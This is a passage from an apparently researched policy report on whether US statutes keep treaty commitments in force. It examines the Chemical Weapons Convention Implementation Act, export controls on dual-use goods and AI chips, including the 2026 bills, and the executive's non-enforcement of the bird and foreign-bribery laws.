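| Part of the Act | Link to the Convention | Likely effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal ban | The Act supplies its own definitions | Continues |
| Loss of export privileges | Depends only on a violation of the ban | Continues, if the president chooses to use it |
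| Routine inspections | A warrant requires the treaty to be in force for the United States | End |
| Challenge inspections | Only another member can request one | End |
| Company records | Cover chemicals "subject to the Convention" | Probably continue, but companies could dispute it |
| Company reports | Limited to what the OPCW needs | Probably lapse |
| National authority | Works with the OPCW and carries out the Act | Keeps its domestic duties |
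| Ban on testing agents on people | None | Continues |

The Congressional Research Service notes that member countries may not transfer chemicals from the Convention's two most sensitive schedules to countries outside it. If the United States left, companies in the other 192 member countries would have to stop selling those chemicals to American companies, even if the Act and other American laws stayed the same. The main American chemical industry association supported ratification in 1997, and this rule gives its members a practical reason to oppose withdrawal.

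### Whether the ban binds the government

The Act is less clear about whether its ban applies to the federal government. Its definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, American states and foreign governments, but does not mention the federal government. However, the Act exempts federal agencies that hold a chemical weapon "pending destruction", and they would hardly need an exemption if the ban never applied to them.

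Soldiers and employees of defence contractors are individuals, so the ban covers them. Their exemption allows them, with official authority, to keep, transfer or receive a weapon until it is destroyed, but it doesn't mention making or using one. On the most natural reading, a chemist who obeyed an order to produce sarin for the army after a withdrawal would commit a federal crime.

A president's lawyers might find a way around the ban. The Act defines permitted military purposes twice, and the definitions differ by a word. In the general definitions, the purpose must have no connection with using a chemical weapon *and* must not depend on the chemical's poisonous properties. The criminal chapter joins these conditions with "or", so meeting either one could be enough. This is probably a drafting error, and a court would be unlikely to let it defeat the ban. But the Justice Department would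 decide whether to prosecute, so the question might never reach a court.

Private lawsuits offer outsiders little help in enforcing the ban, because the clearest private rights in the Act protect companies from inspections. Companies can claim compensation if inspectors take their property or leak their secrets, and anyone subject to a search can challenge the Act as unconstitutional. Courts can also order people to comply with the Act or the Convention, but the Act doesn't specify who may ask for such an order, and a judge might well limit that right to the government.

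After a withdrawal, a foreign government worried about new American chemical weapons would therefore depend largely on how the president's lawyers interpret the Act.

### Exceptions that Congress made permanent

A statute can also preserve a country's departures from a treaty while the country is still a member. The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility after deciding that the inspection could threaten national security. The Act forbids anyone to send samples from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

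Many of the Convention's supporters disliked these provisions and called them "treaty-breaking". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Convention has no provision for refusing an inspection, so a refusal could put the United States in breach. Critics also argued that the power to refuse would encourage other countries to copy it, even if no president used it, and that testing every sample inside the United States would reduce confidence in the results.

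Defenders wanted to protect military secrets and companies' trade secrets. A sample can reveal how a company makes a product, and the company has little control over the sample once it is in a foreign laboratory. Industry's worry was reasonable, though by late 2003 no one had been prosecuted for unlawful disclosure.

Critics also had smaller objections to the Act. If a company offers initial evidence that an inspector leaked its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim, which critics thought would invite unfounded cases. The Act exempts certain chemicals that form by accident in waste, mainly to help paper manufacturers. Critics thought this exemption was worded too broadly and would rule out a useful, unintrusive way to take samples.

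The exceptions partly reflect how hard it was to get the treaty approved. Supporters postponed a Senate vote in 1996 because they were unsure of winning. In April 1997 the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. The U.S. Senate (1997) required the president to certify that samples would stay in the country and that officials would get a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection. Another condition protected the military's use of riot control agents such as tear gas in some peacekeeping operations and barred the president from changing a 1975 executive order on the subject.

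The Senate passed the implementing bill unanimously that May. Some supporters objected to parts of it and hoped to fix them in negotiations with the House, but in October 1998 the House put the Senate's text unchanged into a large spending bill. Those supporters were still lobbying for amendments five years later.

A president could remove one of the two main exceptions more easily than the other. The Act says only that the president "may" refuse an inspection, so a president who wanted to comply fully could promise never to do so. Sending a sample to a laboratory in Europe, however, would require a new law. The difficulty of repealing laws would help preserve the criminal ban after withdrawal, but it also helps preserve this departure from normal inspection practice while the country remains a member.

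Two of the Senate's conditions require the president to consult it about a resolution supporting continued membership in the treaty. One applies if the president can no longer certify that the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate export controls on chemicals, remains effective. The other applies if a serious violation by another member continues for more than a year. Neither condition requires the president to get the Senate's consent before leaving the treaty.

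### Unpaid dues

The United States can also weaken the inspections without leaving the treaty, by withholding money from the OPCW. The Act does not require the United States to pay the OPCW, and another of the Senate's conditions bars any payment unless Congress has authorised and appropriated the funds.

*Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) contains a letter from chemical weapons experts warning that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for 2026, about a fifth of the OPCW's budget. In July the organisation's financial advisers had predicted that it might start cancelling or postponing inspections and other routine work by mid-August. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by 23 November the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. Its director-general, Sabrina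 Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

Membership without funding would not affect the criminal ban, but it could have an effect on inspections similar to withdrawal, because the Act's inspection rules achieve nothing if the OPCW can't afford to send inspectors.

### The law that destroyed the stockpile

A separate statute governed America's own chemical weapons. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* requires the Secretary of Defense to destroy the stockpile that existed on 8 November 1985. The law dates from that day, more than seven years before the Convention opened for signature.

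The Defense Department had already declared about 90% of its stockpile of roughly 28,000 tons of chemical agents obsolete in the early 1980s. In 1985 it expected destroying the stockpile to cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion. By April 2002 its estimate was $23.7 billion, about twelve to twenty times as much.

The schedule slipped as well. Domestic law in 1997 required destruction to finish by the end of 2004. The Senate's conditions replaced that date with the Convention's deadline of 29 April 2007, so joining the treaty gave the Defense Department more time. In 1998 outside auditors estimated that each destruction plant had less than a 5% chance of meeting its deadline. The United States then obtained a five-year extension, the longest the Convention allows, but also missed the new deadline of April 2012.

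The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons, all from its own stockpile, in July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) described this as fulfilling one of the Convention's main goals. The destruction was completed eleven years after the treaty's latest possible deadline but nearly six months before a later one Congress had written into the statute.

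Congress and the military decided before the treaty existed to destroy the old weapons, which had little remaining use. The Congressional Research Service also says Congress required the destruction independently of the Convention.

The treaty probably did more to prevent new weapons. The 1985 law covered only the existing stockpile and did not forbid the army to replace it. Until 1992, when it was about to sign the Convention, the United States kept developing binary weapons, which combine two less dangerous chemicals into a lethal one after launch. Without the treaty, it might have destroyed its old weapons and built a smaller, more modern stockpile.

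Local politics best explains how the stockpile was destroyed, and some of the delay. Destruction could not start at a site until state regulators had approved the environmental permits. Governors appointed a nine-member citizens' commission for each state involved, seven of whom had to come from within 50 miles of a storage site. Congress directed the Defense Department to develop ways of neutralising the agents chemically, instead of burning them, at the Kentucky and Colorado depots, and put a manager independent of the army's programme in charge. The plants at those two depots had only just entered the pilot phase in 2003, and they were the last to finish.

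The same local involvement probably made the programme hard to abandon, since people who live near ageing nerve gas have a strong reason to want it gone. Contractors also had a reason to finish, because the law allowed bonuses of up to $110 million for completing destruction early. According to government auditors, frequent changes of leadership and poor planning also contributed to the delay.

If a president had withdrawn the United States from the Convention in 2005, the duty to destroy the stockpile would have remained. The current statutory text adopts the Convention's deadline, "but not later than December 31, 2023". The fixed date is useful because a deadline that depended entirely on the treaty might have lapsed on withdrawal.

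The destruction of the stockpile is only modest evidence of lock-in, because no president seems to have wanted to keep weapons that the military considered obsolete. The result is still unusually secure, because a future government would have to build new weapons, which is much harder than stopping the destruction of old ones.

Although the weapons are gone, the stockpile law still lets the Secretary of Defense make and use toxic chemicals for purposes the Convention does not prohibit, such as testing protective equipment, "consistent with United States obligations" under the treaty. Withdrawal would end those obligations, but the limit on purposes would remain because it refers to what the Convention's text prohibits. A president who wanted new chemical weapons would have to find authority elsewhere.

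### How many members have such a law

Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention lack a complete statute that could outlast withdrawal. By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 had told the OPCW that they had implementing legislation, and the other 27 had none or had not reported any. Only 130 had laws covering the whole minimum list.

OPCW (2021) counted 118 members with complete legislation, and OPCW (2024) counted 128. At the average pace since 2021, the remaining 63 would need about twenty years to complete theirs. The figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 members without reported legislation answered the latest request for information.

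A national law can satisfy the OPCW's checklist and still depend on treaty membership for its definitions. The OPCW wants national laws to link their definitions to the Convention. Some members do this through a general rule that terms in international agreements "to which they are party" have the same meaning in domestic law. If such a country left the Convention, it would no longer be a party, and its courts might have to decide what a chemical weapon was without the treaty's definition.

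## What the record of export controls shows, from missiles to AI chips

The chemical weapons ban rests on both a treaty and a statute. Limits on exporting missile parts, machine tools and AI chips mostly have no treaty behind them, so only domestic law can make them binding on companies. In the United States, these limits have depended more on the president's wishes than on the law's requirements. The statute authorizing the controls expired in 1994, but presidents kept them going for most of the next 24 years. Since 2025, a president has loosened the controls on AI chips under a statute that is still in force.

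### Four groups without a treaty

Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. A precise machine tool can make parts for a car engine or for a centrifuge that enriches uranium. Four informal groups of states, known as export-control regimes, agree on lists of such goods:

| Regime | Began | Main goods | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
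| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, reactors and related equipment | 48 | In | In |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, germs and toxins, and the equipment to make them | 42 and the EU | Out | Out |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, rockets, drones and their parts | 35 | In | Out |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods, including computers | 42 | In | Out |

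Members of export control regimes adopt guidelines and lists by consensus, and each government then applies them under its own law. Under Wassenaar's founding document, members carry out its measures "on the basis of national discretion". No court can hold a government to a regime's list, though an exporter can go to prison for breaking a national export law.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. The group's guidelines rule out such sales to a country that keeps some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors, and several members objected. China replied that an earlier agreement covered the reactors, and it built them.

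Some binding duties exist alongside the regimes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But it lets each government decide which machine tools or chemicals to control, and it does not cover conventional arms or most computer chips.

A government that no longer wants to follow a regime's limits has little reason to withdraw formally, because it can stay a member, interpret the guidelines loosely and approve the exports it wants.

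### More than twenty years of emergency

Congress wrote an expiry date into the Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind American controls on dual-use goods. The Act lapsed on 20 August 1994. Congress revived it in November 2000, but only until August 2001, and then let it lapse again until 2018. In those 24 years, the United States had a dual-use export statute in force for about nine months. (Exports of weapons and nuclear reactors fall under other statutes, which did not lapse.)

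Export controls continued after the Export Administration Act expired in 1994. The day before it expired, President Clinton declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate foreign trade in response to an unusual threat from abroad. His order kept the existing export regulations in force. President George W. Bush issued a similar order in August 2001. Both presidents cited the expiry of the Export Administration Act as part of the reason for the emergency.

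An emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president renews it, so every August the president, from Clinton to Trump, signed a notice of renewal. Courts accepted the arrangement when exporters challenged it.

The lapse of the statute did weaken enforcement. For years the largest civil fine under the emergency law was about $11,000 per violation, roughly a tenth of what the expired Act had allowed for the most sensitive goods. Commerce Department agents lost their own powers to make arrests and carry firearms, and had to get them through the US Marshals Service instead. Congress raised the emergency fines in 2006 and 2007, which suggests that it wanted the controls even though it could not agree on a statute.

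The disagreement was over how strict the controls should be, and nobody with real influence argued for having none. In September 2001 the Senate passed a new export bill by 85 votes to 14, but several House committees wanted something tougher, and the House never passed a version.

These years therefore show little about lock-in, because no president wanted to drop the controls, but they do show that a willing executive can keep a rule in force without its statute. What would happen if the president did nothing was the opposite of the default in the Iran deal, where American sanctions came back once the president stopped renewing the waivers. Here, a president who stopped renewing the emergency would have ended most controls on dual-use goods within a year, without a vote and probably without breaking any law.

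### Duties and powers in the 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. It has no expiry date, so dual-use controls no longer depend on yearly presidential renewal. It restored enforcement agents' powers and set a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison for deliberate violations.

The Act contains a good many duties, but most of them leave the important choice to the executive:

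| Duty | Choice left to the executive |
|---|---|
| The president "shall control" exports of items under American jurisdiction | Which items, and to which countries |
| The Commerce Secretary must keep a list of controlled items | What goes on the list and what comes off |
| The Secretary must keep a list of foreign companies and people who threaten national security | Who goes on it |
| The Secretary must require licences as appropriate | When a licence is needed, and whether to grant it |
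| Officials must run a regular process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" | Which technologies qualify, and how soon |

For most goods, the Act does not require officials to refuse any licence, so it gives them even more discretion than the invented clause under which the Secretary "shall refuse" licences for listed chemicals.

The part on emerging technologies comes closest to a fixed rule. Once officials identify such a technology, they must at least require a licence for exports to any country under an American arms embargo, including China. But officials decide which technologies to identify, and they may approve the licences. The Commerce Department never produced a separate list of foundational technologies, and in 2022 it stopped labelling technologies as either emerging or foundational.

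Outsiders have few ways to object. The Act exempts most of this work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people sue American agencies for acting unlawfully or arbitrarily. Someone could probably still bring a constitutional claim, but a competitor or campaign group that thought Commerce had approved a dangerous export would have trouble getting a judge to review the approval.

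Congress did keep one useful power, access to otherwise confidential licensing records. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, used authority under the Act to publish data on AI chip licences for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The release embarrassed the administration but did not cancel any licence.

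### How drones stopped counting as missiles

The rules on large drones show how far an executive can change export policy without leaving a regime or asking Congress. The missile regime's strictest limits cover any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members set that threshold in 1987 with nuclear-armed missiles in mind, and agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting anything that meets it.

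Large military drones also exceed the threshold. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries well over 500 kilograms and flies much further than 300 kilometres, so the presumption applied to it even though it is slow and works more like an aircraft than a missile. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to China, which is not a member.

The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, but could not get a consensus. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category, where governments decide case by case. The change covered the Reaper, which has a top speed of a little under 500 kilometres an hour.

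The Biden administration kept this policy and, in January 2025, made it easier to export some missiles and space rockets to close partners. In September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review sales of large drones in the same way as sales of crewed fighter aircraft.

Each of these changes may have been sensible. A slow drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear weapon, and the regime's drafters in 1987 did not have drones like the Reaper in mind. But Congress did not vote on any of the changes, and the United States remained a member of the regime throughout. The American arms export statute authorises the president to control exports but does not turn the regime's presumption into a ban. If it had banned exports above the threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, the change announced in 2020 would have needed an act of Congress. The ban would also have been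 harder to correct once drones had made the threshold look outdated.

### National lists after Russia's objections

The consensus rule that frustrated the United States on drones became a bigger problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member can block a change to the control lists. The group has since agreed on few significant additions, although quantum computers and new chipmaking methods have developed quickly.

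Other members began adding controls under their own laws. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands added some advanced lithography machines that September. Spain, France, Britain and Canada adopted similar lists. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and several other technologies, and let exporters ship many of them without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. That gave other governments a reason to match the American list without a formal agreement.

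The European Union's current dual-use regulation replaced an earlier version in 2021 and applies directly in all 27 member countries. Its main annex combines the lists of the four regimes. A member country can control additional items for reasons of public security, and once it publishes them, other members can require licences for the same goods. In September 2025 the European Commission added to the main annex items that most Wassenaar members supported controlling but that the group had not formally adopted. The change took effect that November.

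A European government cannot drop an item from the common annex on its own, so the European list is harder to weaken than the American one. It can still approve individual exports, because national authorities issue the licences.

These lists would probably survive if Wassenaar fell apart, since they have kept growing while the group has been deadlocked. But as with the American emergency orders, the governments that wrote them still want them, so the lists have not yet been tested under a government that does not.

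### AI chips under two presidents

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse one. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, reduced the data rate of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

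A new rule in October 2023 dropped the data-rate test and set limits based on a chip's total computing power and its computing power per unit of area. The rule covered the A800, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip called the H20. An agency could restrict the A800 within about a year because it did not need new legislation. The flexibility of the 2018 Act helped here, because the A800 might have remained uncontrolled for much longer if the statute itself had fixed the 2022 limits.

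The Biden administration used the same flexibility for a far broader rule in January 2025, five days before leaving office. The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries such as China stayed largely cut off. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished AI models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

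Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It did not need a vote in Congress to do this, and the Biden administration had not needed one to create the rule.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The Trump administration halted exports of the chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

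In December 2025 the administration moved to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% cut. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump had personally negotiated the figure. Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and they settled on 25%.

The 2018 Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, which seems to apply here. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The 25% charge may avoid both rules if it is an import tariff, collected when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, describe it as a tariff, while Cameron calls it a licensing fee. The companies that pay it are the obvious plaintiffs, but suing would risk their access to the Chinese market.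 Even a clear prohibition has little effect if the only parties who could enforce it in court prefer the deal, and Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift for us".

### From approvals to smuggling

The data Mast released covered December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that in those six months Commerce approved licences for about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s. According to the House committee, the buyers included companies that the US military lists as Chinese military companies.

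EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. The figures therefore measure how much the executive was willing to permit, which a statute could have limited, rather than how many chips were delivered.

The executive branch appears to have been divided over export controls. Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six high-level sources, report that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China three times in 2026, in May, August and on 5 November. Each time, the sources said, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or his officials held it up. After the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied part of the account and did not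 immediately comment on the rest.

Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Commerce had restricted seven Asian companies by 29 November. If the sources are right, it acted at least six months after the president first agreed. When an agency holds a power on the president's behalf, a reluctant agency head can leave it unused even if the president is willing to use it.

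### The bills before Congress

Members of both parties have responded by trying to write chip controls into statute. As of 5 December 2026, none of their bills had become law, but three were close.

An earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. It would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final text after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the act, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Two days earlier, in the interview with lawmakers, Huang had put the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. A company with that much at stake can be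 expected to keep lobbying after a ban passes, as policy feedback theory suggests.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, as the administration was preparing to license the H200. The bill would add a section on AI chips to the 2018 Act. Mast's committee approved it on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, despite criticism from the White House's AI adviser, according to the law and security publication Lawfare.

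The annual defence bill gives such measures their best chance, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Banks had got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version a week earlier. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that the Senate bill would also include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

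Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach all three to the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. The final text was due within days, and both chambers still had to pass it.

The president would find it awkward to veto a whole defence bill over chips. Trump vetoed one over other matters in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, the only override of his first term.

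| Bill | What it would fix in law | What it would leave to the executive | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; 30 days' notice to Congress before licensing other advanced chips | Licences for chips such as the H200, unless Congress blocks them | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips must have some means of showing whether they have been diverted | Which method to use, and what to do about diversion | Agreed for the defence bill |
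| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Permission to service restricted machines in China | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nothing the president must do; it would extend licensing to the use of chips over the internet | Whether to require such licences at all | Passed the House in January 2026; the AI OVERWATCH Act has language on the same problem |
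| GAIN AI Act | American buyers would come before Chinese ones | Licensing decisions after that | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill, not among the three in the current one |

### A ban and a chance to object

The AI OVERWATCH Act combines two different limits on the president. One is a ban on Blackwell-class chips, which would work like the "shall refuse" clause in the earlier example. Commerce could not lawfully approve a sale while the ban lasted, whatever price the president negotiated. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell sales too, but the ban would rule out that deal.

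The 30-day review is much weaker. It copies a procedure that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Commerce would send each proposed licence to Congress, which could block it by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. But because of *Chadha*, a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, and an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted.

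Arms sales show how hard it is for Congress to override a president's veto. In 1986 both chambers voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of an override. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate fell well short of an override.

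The review could still lead a president to shrink a chip sale to avoid an embarrassing vote, much as Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the 1986 package to win enough Senate votes. Congress would also learn about licences in advance, whereas the data on the 879,000 chips came out almost six months after the last approval they covered.

The bill has become milder in Congress. An early version would have ended existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a new national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. The version that Mast's committee approved in January would have banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, which Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described as codifying existing controls. By December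 the ban had shrunk to 18 months.

The president had not been licensing Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mostly hold the executive to its current policy. The H200 sales, which the president wanted, would face only the weaker review. Veto player theory roughly predicts this, since a bill has to satisfy people who are reluctant to confront the president.

If the defence bill became law in late December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in June 2028, and the decision would go back to the same president for the last seven months of the term. Congress would then need to pass a new law to keep the ban, so deadlock would favour the exporters. If the ban had no end date, deadlock would keep it in place, but it might then restrict chips that were no longer considered advanced. The law could reduce that problem by letting officials update the technical threshold within set bounds.

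### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act might outlast a ban on sales because it would cost companies less each year. It would make the Commerce Department require location checks, inventories or something similar for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has already started to adapt, announcing on 30 November that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for American government audits. Once Nvidia and its customers have installed such a system, repealing the law would save them little.

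The bill leaves a lot to Commerce, however. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism that verifies, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether chips have been diverted. Commerce would choose from about four options, only one of which is on-site inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. That seems a fair criticism, though Commerce could make the visits unannounced.

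Better tracking would address a gap, since Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. But in the cases Caputo and Curi describe, officials already suspected particular companies, and the Commerce Department reportedly still did not act for months. The Chip Security Act would give the department better evidence of diversion but would still let it decide whether to punish the company responsible.

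## When a statute stays in force but the executive stops applying it

Congress gave officials enough discretion over chip exports to loosen the controls without stretching the law's meaning. Officials can also stop applying a statute that forbids something. Since 2017, American administrations have reinterpreted a ban on killing birds, paused enforcement of a ban on foreign bribery and withdrawn the finding behind federal greenhouse-gas rules, all without Congress repealing the statutes. A 2020 act on refrigerant gases has held up better, mainly because Congress wrote yearly limits into it.

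### Accidental killing under the bird law

The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Missouri v. Holland*, makes it illegal to kill a protected bird "by any means or in any manner" without permission. Someone who shoots a swan clearly breaks this law, but it is less clear whether an oil company does when ducks land in an open waste pit and drown. The government's answer has changed with each change of president since 2017, although the United States stayed in its bird treaties the whole time.

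A lot of money can depend on whether the Migratory Bird Treaty Act covers unintentional killing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP agreed to pay $100 million for violating the Act, although it had not killed the birds on purpose.

These are the main steps in the dispute, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act*:

| Date | Instrument | Does the Act cover accidental killing? |
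|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2017 | Legal opinion, Interior Department | Yes |
| 22 December 2017 | Legal opinion | No |
| 11 August 2020 | Federal court ruling | Yes; the December 2017 opinion is unlawful |
| 7 January 2021 | Regulation | No |
| 8 March 2021 | Legal opinion | Yes |
| 4 October 2021 | Regulation revoking the January one | Yes |
| 11 April 2025 | Legal opinion | No, except in one court district |

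The 2020 ruling came from lawsuits that environmental groups and eight states filed in 2018. The Interior Department, which oversees the Fish and Wildlife Service, argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Judge Valerie Caproni, in Manhattan, let the case go ahead and then struck down the opinion.

The Biden administration restored the broad reading but did little to make it last. It planned a permit system for accidental killing, which would have given companies a reason to accept the rule, but withdrew the draft from White House review in December 2023. In October 2024, two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to make the Act explicitly cover accidental killing, but it did not pass.

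The April 2025 reversal therefore took one page. The Interior Department's *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025) cites the president's order to remove burdens on energy production and criticizes the Biden administration for dropping the appeal of Caproni's ruling before a higher court could hear it. It contains no new argument about what the statute means. It directs staff to follow the 2017 opinion everywhere except in the Southern District of New York, where Caproni sits.

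Bloomberg Government's *Trump Allows Migratory Bird Killings, Cancels Further Protection* (2025) described this as defying the 2020 ruling. That seems fair, since a ruling that strikes down an agency's opinion normally applies nationwide. But the department has some legal support, because the National Law Review points out that federal appeals courts disagree about whether the law covers accidental killing.

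Officials can stop applying a law to one industry and still use it against another. In July 2025 the department announced a review of whether bird deaths at wind farms count as "incidental" takings under the Act. As the Harvard programme observes, this is hard to reconcile with an opinion that only intentional killing counts.

The Act may also still influence cautious companies. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so a company whose waste pit killed birds in June 2025 could be charged until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. The company would argue that it had relied on the government's published reading, and it might win, but putting a net over the pit is cheap compared with the risk of prosecution.

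### A pause in bribery cases

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Congress amended it in 1998 to carry out an anti-bribery convention that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, negotiated in 1997. The United States has not left that convention either.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to pause action under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days and write new guidelines, according to Skadden's *Deputy Attorney General Issues FCPA Guidelines Resuming Limited Enforcement* (2025). In April, prosecutors dropped a long-running case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, shortly before their trial.

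The Justice Department issued the guidelines on 9 June, 119 days into the pause, according to Fenwick's *DOJ Unpauses FCPA Enforcement with New Limits*. They are meant to limit "undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad" and to focus enforcement on conduct that directly harms American interests. Lowenstein Sandler's *The End of 180 Days of Uncertainty* reported that the department had also closed current investigations. Skadden expected prosecutors to look harder at foreign companies whose bribes put American competitors at a disadvantage.

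These aims seem to conflict with the convention. Under Article 5, bribery investigations "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", but the guidelines make that interest one of the tests for opening a case. The United States may therefore be failing to comply with a treaty it still belongs to, even though Congress has not changed the statute.

Enforcement resumed, at least in part. In November 2025 a Guatemalan phone company agreed to pay about $118 million to settle a bribery case that had begun years earlier. These investigations take years, so the number of cases in 2025 would mostly reflect decisions by earlier prosecutors. A fall in new investigations might not show up in settlements until 2028 or later.

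The bribery pause differs from the bird opinion because the Justice Department did not claim that the Act permits anything new. A company that paid a bribe during the pause still committed a crime, and a later administration could prosecute it within the usual time limit. Other governments can also act. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025, and in April California's attorney general warned companies that bribing foreign officials could still break the state's unfair competition law.

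### Why courts rarely order a prosecution

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes it unlikely that a court would order the Justice Department to bring more bribery cases. Death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and an appeals court sided with the prisoners. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

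The Court reasoned that judges are badly placed to second-guess an agency's decisions about whether a violation is worth its limited staff and money, whether it would win, and whether the case fits its priorities. It added that an agency that does nothing isn't using force against anyone, so courts have less to protect people from. It also compared a decision not to act to a prosecutor's choice not to seek an indictment, which American courts have long declined to review.

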